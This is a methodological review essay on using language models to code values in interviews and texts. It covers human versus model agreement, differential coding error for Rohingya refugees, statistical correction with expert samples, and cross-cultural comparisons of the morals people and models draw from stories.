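Suppose that, in an invented message, a teacher asks for a lesson in which nine-year-olds read an article about volcanoes and find its main idea. Two coders who trained together both assign only "Entire Lesson Planning", so their Jaccard similarity is 1. A model assigns both that code and "ELA Skills Development", so its similarity with each coder is 1/2. A verifier who regards finding the main idea as a reading skill will choose the model's set, even though it is less similar to the coders' sets than they are to each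 other.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared a conservative bias, applying some codes too narrowly. Part of this bias may come from fatigue rather than interpretation. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) compared routine human labelling, in batches of over 10,000 items, with an expert's later review of disputed cases. The original labels were nearly always right, but for most categories the annotators had found only about half of the correct ones. One annotator had failed to tag "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as coming from a vegetarian, and a model flagged the omission.

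Narrow coding doesn't fully explain the numbers, though. A cautious coder should usually be right when she applies a code, but the verifier endorsed only 30% of the disputed human uses of "ELA Skills Development". One possible reason is that the models had also coded the clearest cases, so only the less clear ones were disputed.

The verifier and the models may also have agreed partly because neither had access to the conventions the coders had developed in training. The coders had settled borderline cases in discussions that the verifier and the models were not part of, and their definitions may not have captured every decision, as happened with Dunivin's code "Academic Repute". This would count against the human coders only if their conventions were poor.

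Models share coding tendencies that differ from people's. Pairs of models in the study had Jaccard similarities of 0.37 to 0.68, and Opus, Gemini Flash and GPT-5.5, from three different companies, formed a close group. When all five models assigned a code to a message, a human coder had also assigned it only 63% of the time. Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model.

*Value Faces* (2026) also found that models largely agree on the order of a person's values. Twelve models read 245 conversations and rated a participant on the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include security, tradition and benevolence. The average rank correlation between models was 0.81. This agreement could reflect one shared bias, as could a majority vote among models.

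### How much rests on one verifier

Another expert might have chosen differently, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* reports an earlier blind comparison in which four experts chose between human and model codes for 24 passages from interviews with software engineers. The coding phase used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Together, the experts preferred the models' codes in 58 of 95 choices, or 61%. Individually, they did so in 20 of 23, 15 of 24, 13 of 24 and 10 of 24. With only one of these experts, the result could have ranged from a strong preference for the models' codes to a slight preference for the human ones.

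The researchers suspected that the models' codes won partly because they were concise and well worded, even when they fitted the speaker's intent less closely. Good wording may also partly explain why readers in other experiments prefer morals written by models. It could hardly have affected the results of Liu and colleagues, because people and models chose labels from the same list. That is a strength of their design, but it also means the study can't show whether people or models would invent better codes.

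The comparison may also have favored larger sets of codes. The verifier chose between whole sets, so the endorsement figures for single codes are inferences. If one set has three codes and the other has one, the verifier may choose the larger set for one good code even if the other two are poor. The three best models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people, so a verifier who liked fuller answers would have tended to prefer the models' sets. That preference can't fully explain the results, since the verifier often rejected codes that models had added, such as "Tiered Scaffolding".

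The counts are also small, since half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs. If every code had 18 and the verifier chose at random, eight or nine of the 72 codes would still show an endorsement rate of two thirds or more. The finding that agreement and preference can diverge is fairly secure because it appears across many codes, but a list of which codes to give to a model is much less secure.

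### Moral language that annotators left unmarked

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, studied material more closely related to values. About 700 people had labelled more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick then labelled the same texts.

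The annotators often disagreed. A majority vote would have discarded the minority's marks, so Skorski and Landowska used a Bayesian method that estimates each annotator's error rates and each text's probable label together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of posts express care. Annotators notice it in half of those posts and wrongly see it in 5% of the others. One annotator out of three marks a post:

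care: 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.038

no care: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.032

probability of care = 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.032) ≈ 0.54

The post probably expresses care, even though two of the three annotators left it unmarked. By this measure, human annotators missed 52.7% of moral content on average, while the models missed 19.4%. The models produced more false positives (16.1% against 10.1%) but typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators on accuracy.

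One weakness of the method is that it counted each model as another annotator, so the model's own labels helped set the standard for judging it. The news collection had 73,001 human annotations for 54,867 passages. Most passages had only one human annotator, so the model supplied half of the evidence for them.

Four months earlier, in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), the same two researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, that models miss much of the moral content in text. In that paper, they counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. On the Reddit comments, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of sanctity cases by that standard and 7.9% by the Bayesian one. The prompts may have differed, but much of the change probably comes from the standard. When only one annotator marks a rare foundation, the Bayesian method tends to treat the mark as a mistake, while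 the earlier rule counted the foundation as present.

Skorski and Landowska also consulted an independent expert, who sided with the AI in "the vast majority of cases". They chose posts in which a model had marked substantially more moral content than the annotators had. They give no count and don't say whether the expert knew which labels came from the AI. The selection is a bigger problem, because such a sample can't reveal moral content that the models missed. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) points out that reviewing only disagreements also overlooks cases where annotators and models are both wrong.

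People who settle disagreements over a code may also lean towards deciding that it applies. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers judged whether summaries contained unsupported claims, in cases where two models agreed with each other but not with the existing human label. The reviewers decided that the summaries did contain such claims in 83% of cases from one dataset and 73% from another. The original annotators may well have missed those claims, but reviewers who are looking for a problem can often find one.

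One published example shows how hard the expert's job was. A Reddit user condemned a therapist's conduct as "immoral and extremely disrespectful". No annotator marked a moral foundation, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five, and its reason for including sanctity was that the writer treats confidentiality as sacred. The annotators seem to have missed something, but the comment doesn't clearly call anything sacred. The Reddit collection also has a label for thin morality, meaning moral judgment without a particular foundation, and the July paper counted such cases as having no foundation. If *Beyond Human Judgment* did the same, annotators may have labeled some of the apparently unmarked comments as thin morality.

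### Who is the expert on a community's values?

Liu and colleagues' verifier was a plausible judge because the messages came from educators and the verifier had taught in schools. In studies of values, researchers have usually chosen someone who knows the theory behind the codes. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, used one experienced linguist's labels as the standard for how TED speakers express feelings and judge people and things. Three models' labels agreed more with the linguist's than with those of 24 students, who agreed poorly among themselves. The linguist is a sensible authority on the categories, but whether a speaker meant a remark as praise is partly for the speaker to say.

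The difficulty grows when the experts come from outside the community. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) analysed twelve two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes and anxieties. Six anthropologists, economists and investment specialists separately identified each person's most prominent Schwartz values, then the top three were determined by majority vote. Agreement among the experts was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389). All four models, including Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, identified "security" far more often than the experts did. The models may have been biased towards security, or the experts may have overlooked it. A seventh expert of the same kind could not settle the question, but the interviewees might have been able to.

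Choosing a judge from the community helps, but community members also disagree with one another. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans which values they saw in posts from the social network X. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for others, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Overall, people agreed little with one another, and even less with an off-the-shelf GPT model. Epstein and colleagues argue that such questions have no single correct answer, and they trained a model to predict each person's reading from a few examples. Its predictions matched a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did.

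That answer suits readers' impressions of a post better than it suits an interview. A reader who finds a post humble is reporting their own impression, but the mother who wanted her son to "live with dignity" meant something in particular, and a stranger can misread it. She is the best person to check a code about what she meant. Researchers could make member checking blind by showing her the two anonymous sets, {dignity, duty} and {duty, ambition}, with plain definitions, and asking which comes closer to her meaning.

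The expert is only one witness to what her whole community values. An elder, a priest and a daughter who has moved away may choose different sets of codes, so a researcher who appoints one of them as the expert has already taken a side. It would be better to ask several people in different positions and report their choices separately, because a 50–50 split in the combined choices could mean either that nobody had a preference or that two halves of the community had opposite preferences.

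## Error audits: whether mistakes depend on who is speaking

Pooled results can also hide differences in the mistakes a model makes for different groups of speakers. Suppose 100 refugees and 100 people from the host community are interviewed about what they want for their children, and careful human coders find that 30 in each group express a wish for dignity. Two models then code the same interviews.

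| | Human coders | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees coded "dignity" | 30 | 30 (23 rightly, 7 wrongly) | 20 (18 rightly, 2 wrongly) |
| Hosts coded "dignity" | 30 | 30 (23 rightly, 7 wrongly) | 40 (28 rightly, 12 wrongly) |
| Agreement with human coders | – | 86% | 86% |
| Kappa | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both models reach "substantial" agreement, and both get the total right, at 60 people out of 200. But Model B creates a 20-point gap between refugees and hosts, who don't actually differ. It makes 14 mistakes about each group, so its accuracy is the same for both, but it mostly misses the value in refugees and mostly finds it in hosts who don't express it. The gap would be highly significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.002), and coding thousands more interviews would only make the false result look more certain.

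This is differential error, meaning that the rate of coding errors depends on who is speaking, which distorts comparisons between groups. Model A's mistakes are equally common in both groups, so they don't create a gap where none exists, but they would shrink a real one. If 20 refugees and 40 hosts had actually expressed the value, Model A would count about 23 and 37.

A model could end up like Model B by missing values that are expressed in unfamiliar words. A host might say "I want her to live with dignity", while a refugee says he wants his son to walk to the market without showing anyone a card. A coder who knows the camp would recognize the same value in both statements, but a model might detect it only in the host's. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists this among systematic errors, noting that biases in training data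 can make a model perform worse for some linguistic styles or demographic groups.

### Hopes for a child in Cox's Bazar

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, checked whether models' errors depended on who was speaking. They used 2,407 open-ended interviews from Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live in camps near local residents. Both refugees and locals talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer.

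Their codebook separates ambition from aspiration, a distinction adapted from the philosopher Agnes Callard. An ambition is concrete and measurable, such as wanting a child to become a doctor or reach a certain level of schooling. An aspiration is an intangible hope about values, religious or secular, such as wanting the child to live with dignity or be a good human being. Other codes record parents' capacity to pursue these hopes, including whether they lack money or rely on God. In the invented interview with the cleaner, the office job would be coded as an ambition and "live with dignity" as a secular aspiration.

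Ashwin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 19 of the codes. Each prompt included a definition and four worked examples with reasons. The models read the interviews in machine-translated English. Transcribers had already translated the Rohingya interviews into Bengali, so those speakers' words were translated twice.

The alternative was iQual, which the same researchers had developed with others. It trains a small, separate model for each code. A program turns every question and answer into numbers, for example by counting words and giving less weight to common ones, and a classifier learns which patterns go with the sociologists' label. The program tries many combinations of text representation and classifier, and keeps the one that best predicts labels not used in training. The researchers held back 200 coded interviews for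 the final test.

| Coder | Mean F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.542 | 96.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.414 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.290 | 85.4% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.274 | 85.1% |

ChatGPT made about three times as many mistakes as iQual, although their accuracy scores look close. Using ChatGPT to write extra training examples for iQual made no real difference (F1 of 0.541). iQual had a large advantage because it was trained on hundreds of interviews coded by the same sociologists whose labels it had to predict, while ChatGPT had four examples per code. The result can help a team that already has such coded interviews choose a method, but it doesn't show that a word-counting program is better at interpreting interviews than a language model.

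All three language models applied most codes too often. The sociologists found these parents' aspirations almost evenly divided, with secular ones about 1.2 times as common as religious ones. In ChatGPT's coding, secular aspirations were about 3 times as common, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the parents' aspirations were mostly secular.

Better prompts might have prevented some of the mistakes, much as retitling a code did for Dunivin. The prompt's definition of a secular aspiration includes "achieving professional success", which sounds more like an ambition, and omits dignity. The prompts for the capacity codes use a science summer camp and a robotics club as examples, which have little in common with life in a refugee camp.

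### Which speakers the models got wrong

Ashwin and colleagues then ran a regression for each code to see whether the model's errors could be predicted from characteristics of the speaker, such as refugee status, sex, education, income, number of children and experience of trauma. If errors were unrelated to the speaker, about one of the 19 codes should have had a significant result by chance. ChatGPT had significant results for 10 codes, each version of Llama 2 for 8, and iQual for 1.

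Refugee status reliably predicted ChatGPT's errors on four codes: having no ambition for the child, wanting a secular job, wanting only a low level of education, and relying on God. Relative to the sociologists' coding, ChatGPT applied each of these codes 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points less to refugees than to otherwise similar hosts. Refugee status did not reliably predict errors on the secular aspirations code, but ChatGPT overused that code more with better-educated parents.

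Many of the codes are rare, so these differences of a few points can change a conclusion. In the sociologists' codes, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their child. With ChatGPT's codes, the difference was reversed and not significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had lower educational ambitions for sons than for daughters, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this.

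The comparison probably favors iQual. The regressions covered 667 interviews, far more than the 200 held back for testing, so they apparently included many that iQual had been trained on. They also included the interview round as a predictor, and for one of ChatGPT's ten codes it was the only predictor that was individually significant. On the other nine codes, ChatGPT's errors depended on something about the speaker, which is still strong evidence of differential error in GPT-3.5. It is less clear how much of this differential error came from the model and how much from the prompts or the translations.

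### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) published a journal version under the same title and added Llama 3. It says that training a small model on expert codes "may be preferable", which is slightly more cautious than the working paper's "probably". Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the problem would continue as models improved, but nobody appears to have repeated the test on these interviews with a model from 2025 or 2026. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) still relies on the 2023 working paper as evidence that errors in interview coding vary with the characteristics of the people interviewed.

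*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) is the closest thing to a retest, though it is not a replication. It evaluated 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found the bias its title describes, so the general concern also applies to models newer than GPT-3.5. Some models also failed to return usable labels, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a completion rate of only 69.6% in one experiment. The researchers attribute this to the required output format rather than the content, but missing labels would still distort comparisons if they were more common for some speakers than others.

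Other recent studies found related problems but did not check whether errors depended on the speaker. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) found that three models, including Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, reached a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.44 and overused one code by up to 5.25 times. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on German survey answers and found that models without further training were not necessarily better than other computational methods.

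Models' annotations may also depend on who the speaker seems to be. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that signs of prestige shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points, and recommends removing identities when they are not part of what the researcher is measuring. This is sensible, but it wouldn't help with the refugee who talks about walking to the market, because the problem there is in the words themselves. Running the model several times and taking a majority vote wouldn't help either. When Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time, each model's codes agreed with its earlier ones at a kappa of at least 0.87, so most of its disagreements with people would have come up again.

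### Wrong conclusions from accurate labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often errors in a model's labels change a study's conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma, on 37 tasks from 21 datasets. They divided the texts in each task into two groups, such as those by male and female authors, and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They ran each of 2,361 comparisons with the human labels, then with the labels from each model and prompt.

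When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one 26.3% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for these two situations:

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 ≈ 31%

For the smallest models the figure was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

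High agreement with the human labels gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. Models with an F1 score of 0.96 on one task had a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion, and an F1 of 0.93 on another task came with a 50% risk. For several models and tasks, the conclusions were worse than if the same number of errors had been scattered at random, as one would expect if the errors were differential. Strong agreement among the human annotators did not predict a lower risk.

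Researchers can also get the result they want through their choice of model and prompt. In 94.4% of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

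The 31% figure doesn't mean that about a third of published findings based on model labels are wrong. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a changed conclusion, and errors were most common near the threshold. About half of the comparisons divided the texts by keywords rather than by facts about their authors or sources, and the models are now old. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so their tasks were probably clearer than coding for dignity or aspiration.

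### Correcting the errors with a human-coded sample

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a way to use a model's labels without trusting them. Their method, design-based supervised learning, uses a random sample of expert codes to estimate the model's errors and remove them from the final comparison. In a simple form, it works like this:

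1. The model codes every interview.
2. The researchers draw a random sample of the interviews, and experts code it.
3. For each sampled interview, the researchers take the difference between the expert's code and the model's, divide it by the probability of selecting that interview, and add the result to the model's code.
4. They leave the other interviews as the model coded them and compare the groups using the corrected values.

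If *m* is the model's code, *h* the expert's and π the probability of selection, the corrected value for a sampled interview is:

*m* + (*h* − *m*) / π

Take Model B again, and suppose experts check a random half of the interviews, so π is 0.5. A wish for dignity that the model missed gets the value 0 + (1 − 0)/0.5 = 2, and a false alarm gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1. These values make no sense for one person, but each checked interview also stands in for one that nobody checked. On average, the sample will contain 6 of the 12 missed refugees and 1 of the 2 false alarms about refugees. For hosts, it will contain 1 miss and 6 false alarms. Each miss raises the total by 2 and each false alarm lowers it by 2:

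refugees: 20 + (6 × 2) − (1 × 2) = 30

hosts: 40 + (1 × 2) − (6 × 2) = 30

The correction removes the false gap in this example, but a real sample will rarely split so neatly, so the corrected estimate needs a margin of error that reflects how few interviews the experts checked. The full method also improves on the model's raw codes by training a second model to predict the expert's code from those codes and other information about the document.

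The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the researchers know each interview's probability of being selected for checking and no probability is zero. They can sample more refugees than hosts, but they can't check only the puzzling interviews, because then they would learn nothing about mistakes in the ones that looked easy.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used expert labels to correct estimates from real datasets. On one task, the language model Flan-UL2 detected misinformation with 77.6% accuracy but misestimated how common it was by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed almost all of this bias and left a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the expert labels alone. On several harder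 tasks, adding the model's labels to the experts' barely improved the estimates.

Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about correction. In their tests, simply adding 100 human labels to a model's labels left a false-positive rate of at least 30%, while using the human labels alone lowered it to about 10%. Statistical correction could reduce it to the conventional 5%, but it raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

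Egami and colleagues measure how far an estimate is from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues count findings of statistical significance. Both find that uncorrected labels are unsafe for comparing groups and that corrected results depend mostly on the human-coded sample. A team that has already coded several hundred interviews should therefore check whether a model adds enough precision to be worth using.

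### When the human codes are contested

Statistical correction treats the experts' codes as the truth. Suppose that, by the parents' own account, 40 refugees and 30 hosts spoke about dignity, but the coders missed ten refugees who expressed it in unfamiliar ways. The corrected counts would still be 30 and 30, hiding the real difference. Having the same people code a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without fixing the error. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate expert codes, which may not be feasible to obtain in some settings.

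Some human errors are easy to repair. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) examined codes that a model appeared to have added wrongly. In 96% of these cases in one dataset and 66% in another, the human coder had departed from the codebook's definition. Researchers can recode such passages before using them to correct a model. But if all the coders share a bias, as Liu and colleagues' coders may have, they may not find it by rechecking one another's work.

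People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) therefore collects more human labels from the groups whose judgments a model predicts worst. On one dataset, the model's labels differed from those of Black evaluators 38% of the time, compared with 23 to 30% for other ethnic groups. On the two other datasets, its error was fairly similar across groups. The paper grouped the people who judged the texts, not the speakers.

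An interview study could adapt the idea by having refugees, hosts and sociologists each code the same random sample, and running the correction separately with each group's codes. If all three versions showed the same gap between refugees and hosts, the finding would be much more convincing. If the versions differed, the researchers would have to report each one separately.

Interviewees may also disagree with the codebook. A Rohingya father who hopes his son will be a good human being may see no difference between goodness and faith, and so object to a codebook that separates religious from secular aspirations. Correcting coding errors can make the count under each heading more accurate, but it can't show that he would have rejected the headings.

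## Cross-cultural experiments: the morals that people and models draw from the same stories

Experiments on story morals let people and models say in their own words what a story teaches, so even someone who rejects a codebook's headings can answer. Without preset codes, researchers can see how widely the readings range and whether a model's readings show homogenization, a narrowing of that range.

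### Fourteen stories in fourteen languages

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) illustrates the task with Aesop's ant, which refuses to share its food with the grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share.

The experiment used Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, including Egypt, Korea, Brazil and Hungary. Translation software translated every summary into the languages of the other 13 countries, which made 196 passages. For each passage, three people who spoke the language and lived in a matching region each wrote a one-sentence moral, giving 588 morals.

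Seven models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller open models) each wrote one moral per passage. Their instructions were to imagine being a native speaker who had grown up in the country concerned and to give values that were "widely accepted in your culture". The people were asked only for the story's central lesson.

People and models drew different morals from a Dutch detective novel, for example. People's morals included "Even an old hand can make a mistake" (Czech), "Trust your gut, you may be right" (English) and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy" (Korean). The word "justice" appears in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and 7 of Gemini's, but in one of the 14 human morals that Wu and Piper print beside them.

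### Why an average reading is close to everyone

Wu and Piper compared morals using embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Two morals for the same story | Mean similarity |
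|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and Gemini, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini in two languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two languages | 0.68 |

The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini drew were therefore closer to those of individual people than people's were to one another's, but they varied much less across languages than people's did. The smaller models' morals were less similar to people's, with similarities of 0.34 to 0.40.

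Wu and Piper suggest that the two results, which look contradictory, both come from models writing something near the average of many human readings. If four houses stand 100 metres to the north, south, east and west of a village square, the distance between two houses is 161 metres on average, but someone in the square is only 100 metres from each. Similarly, a moral near the average can be closer to each person's reading than those readings are to one another, even if it matches none of them.

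A model whose answers are near the center of the range of morals people draw from a story will look like an excellent match for everybody. If that center is nearly the same in every language, the model will give nearly the same answer in all 14.

A rough calculation can test this explanation. If people's morals and a model's morals scattered independently around the same centre, the similarity between a person and the model would be the square root of the product of the two groups' internal similarities:

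Gemini: √(0.42 × 0.57) ≈ 0.49

GPT-4o: √(0.42 × 0.68) ≈ 0.53

The measured figure is 0.47 for both models. That is close to the value expected for Gemini under this explanation but lower than expected for GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4o's morals cluster around a point somewhat away from the human average. Its constant use of "justice" would have that effect. The calculation is approximate, partly because it ignores sentence length, and longer morals tended to score as more similar.

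Wu and Piper also discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-generated, and collected replacements. This could have made people's morals seem less like the models' than they are, but restoring the discarded morals did not change the direction of the results.

### Which morals readers prefer

In a second survey, people from the same language groups read a story and chose which of two morals better captured its lesson. The survey used five of the stories and produced over 2,100 choices. Some morals came from the reader's own language group, some came from another group, and some had been written for a different story.

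Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, even when the human moral was written for the right story by someone from their own language group. Between two human morals, they strongly preferred one written for the right story and slightly preferred one from their own group. Culture therefore mattered a little, but less than whatever made GPT-4o's morals attractive, which Wu and Piper suggest was their fluency or generality.

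This survey could not have detected homogenization, because each reader saw only one pair of morals at a time. Every story had 42 human morals. If each reader reasonably prefers a central moral to a stranger's unusual one, their combined choices may replace the 42 with a single moral.

### Schwartz's ten values

Wu and Piper also compared the values behind the morals, using Shalom Schwartz's list of ten:

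- Power is status and control over others, and achievement is success by society's standards.
- Hedonism is pleasure, and stimulation is novelty and excitement.
- Self-direction is independence of thought and action.
- Universalism is concern for all people and nature, and benevolence is concern for those close to one.
- Tradition is respect for custom or religion, conformity is restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms, and security is safety and stability.

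GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled every moral with any of the ten values it expressed. These are some of the percentages from GPT-4o's labels:

| Whose morals | Security | Self-direction | Benevolence | Universalism | Hedonism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's | 17.3 | 16.2 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o's | 44.9 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini's | 24.0 | 33.2 | 26.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

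By the same labels, 35.9% of the human morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. With Gemini's labels, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, though the 0.1% can't be exact, since one of the models' 392 morals would be 0.3%. Gemini also found security in 65% of the human morals, compared with GPT-4o's 17%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which model labelled the morals, although both found more values in the models' morals than in people's.

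Wu and Piper conclude that models overuse common values and underuse rare ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. Both sets of labels support the claim about common values, but the evidence for the claim about rare ones is weaker. By Gemini's labels, achievement was slightly more common in the models' morals than in people's. Power and hedonism were rarer in the models' morals by both sets of labels, but the counts are tiny, since 2.7% of the human morals is about 16 sentences and 1.0% of Gemini's is two.

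A moral without a Schwartz value can still express an outlook. One Dutch reader drew the lesson "Fate always finds you" from the Korean story, which doesn't clearly fit any value on the list. Models' morals also tend to name their values explicitly, which makes them easier for another model to label. The prompt asked the models, but not the human readers, for widely accepted values, which may explain some of the models' concentration on common values.

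### How much of the lost variety is cultural

Most of the variety lost in what Wu and Piper call cultural flattening may have been between individuals rather than cultures. Morals that people drew in the same language were only 0.011 more similar to each other than morals drawn in different languages, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The appendix reports nearly the same difference, 0.010, but with a p-value of 0.005, so the difference appears small and its statistical significance is uncertain.

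If a model had erased every difference between language groups but kept all the differences between individuals, the similarity of its morals across languages would have risen from 0.42 to about 0.43. The similarity was 0.57 for Gemini and 0.68 for GPT-4o.

The study may understate cultural differences among people. Participants read short summaries instead of the novels, usually in machine translation. Each passage had only three readers, all recruited through one online platform. Wu and Piper found no sign that translation made readers' morals more or less alike, but the summaries may still have left out details that a Hungarian or Egyptian reader would have noticed in the book. Each model also wrote only one moral per passage, so the study can't show how much a model's morals vary within a language.

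Models draw on a narrower range of values than people do within a single language too. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) took 1,618 everyday dilemmas in English from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and compared the commenters' reasons with those of ten models, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. It sorted the values mentioned into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, but autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, against 5.5% of people's. The models matched the split in human verdicts well when nearly everyone agreed and poorly when opinion was divided.

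*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) gives better evidence that models also understate cultural differences. It uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating. Differences between individuals largely cancel out in these averages.

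The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. They were also poor at showing which societies were stricter, with mean correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over behavior they find vulgar.

The low correlations are a more serious problem than the narrow spread of the estimates. A forecaster who knows little about a society should guess close to the overall average, so some shrinkage is sensible. Squared error is lowest when the ratio of the estimates' spread to the real spread equals the correlation. That ratio should have been roughly 0.2 to 0.3, but it was 0.43 to 0.49, so the models' estimates varied more than their accuracy justified, even though they varied less than the real values. The respondents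 were mostly students and not a representative sample, though limiting the comparison to students barely changed GPT-5's accuracy.

### Moral judgments across languages

Some experiments find large differences between languages, but these don't necessarily match differences between the communities that speak those languages. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a collection of moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Speakers of each language chose between two actions in each dilemma, filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values, and wrote short descriptions of themselves.

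Three small models, the largest with eight billion parameters, then tried to predict a person's choice from the questionnaires, the self-description or the person's earlier choices. The moral questionnaire helped most, but even with it the predictions were not significantly better than chance. This is a reason for caution about inferring someone's decisions from a profile of their values, though the study did not test whether another person could have predicted those decisions. Across UniMoral's other tasks, which included identifying the principle behind a choice, the models were weakest in Arabic and Hindi.

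In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used UniMoral and three other collections to test 13 open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and, in a revised version of the paper, Qwen3.5 27B. On UniMoral, they scored the models against the majority choice of people who spoke each language. The F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

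The reasons varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to classify Qwen3.5 27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty came first. An expert who checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi agreed reasonably well with Llama's classifications.

Among the people who answered the dilemmas, concern for care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and other moral values predicted them only occasionally. Changing the language therefore changed the models' verdicts without making them reflect the values of its speakers. The low scores in Arabic and Hindi may simply mean that the models handle those languages badly, which would also make their answers vary. More varied answers are an improvement only if they bring a model closer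 to the people concerned.

### Proverbs

Proverbs test whether a model can understand a lesson expressed through a community's own imagery. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), which has models write stories from proverbs, gives the Arabic example "He who does not know a falcon will roast it". To understand it, a reader has to know that falcons are prestigious in Arab cultures, so roasting one is a foolish waste.

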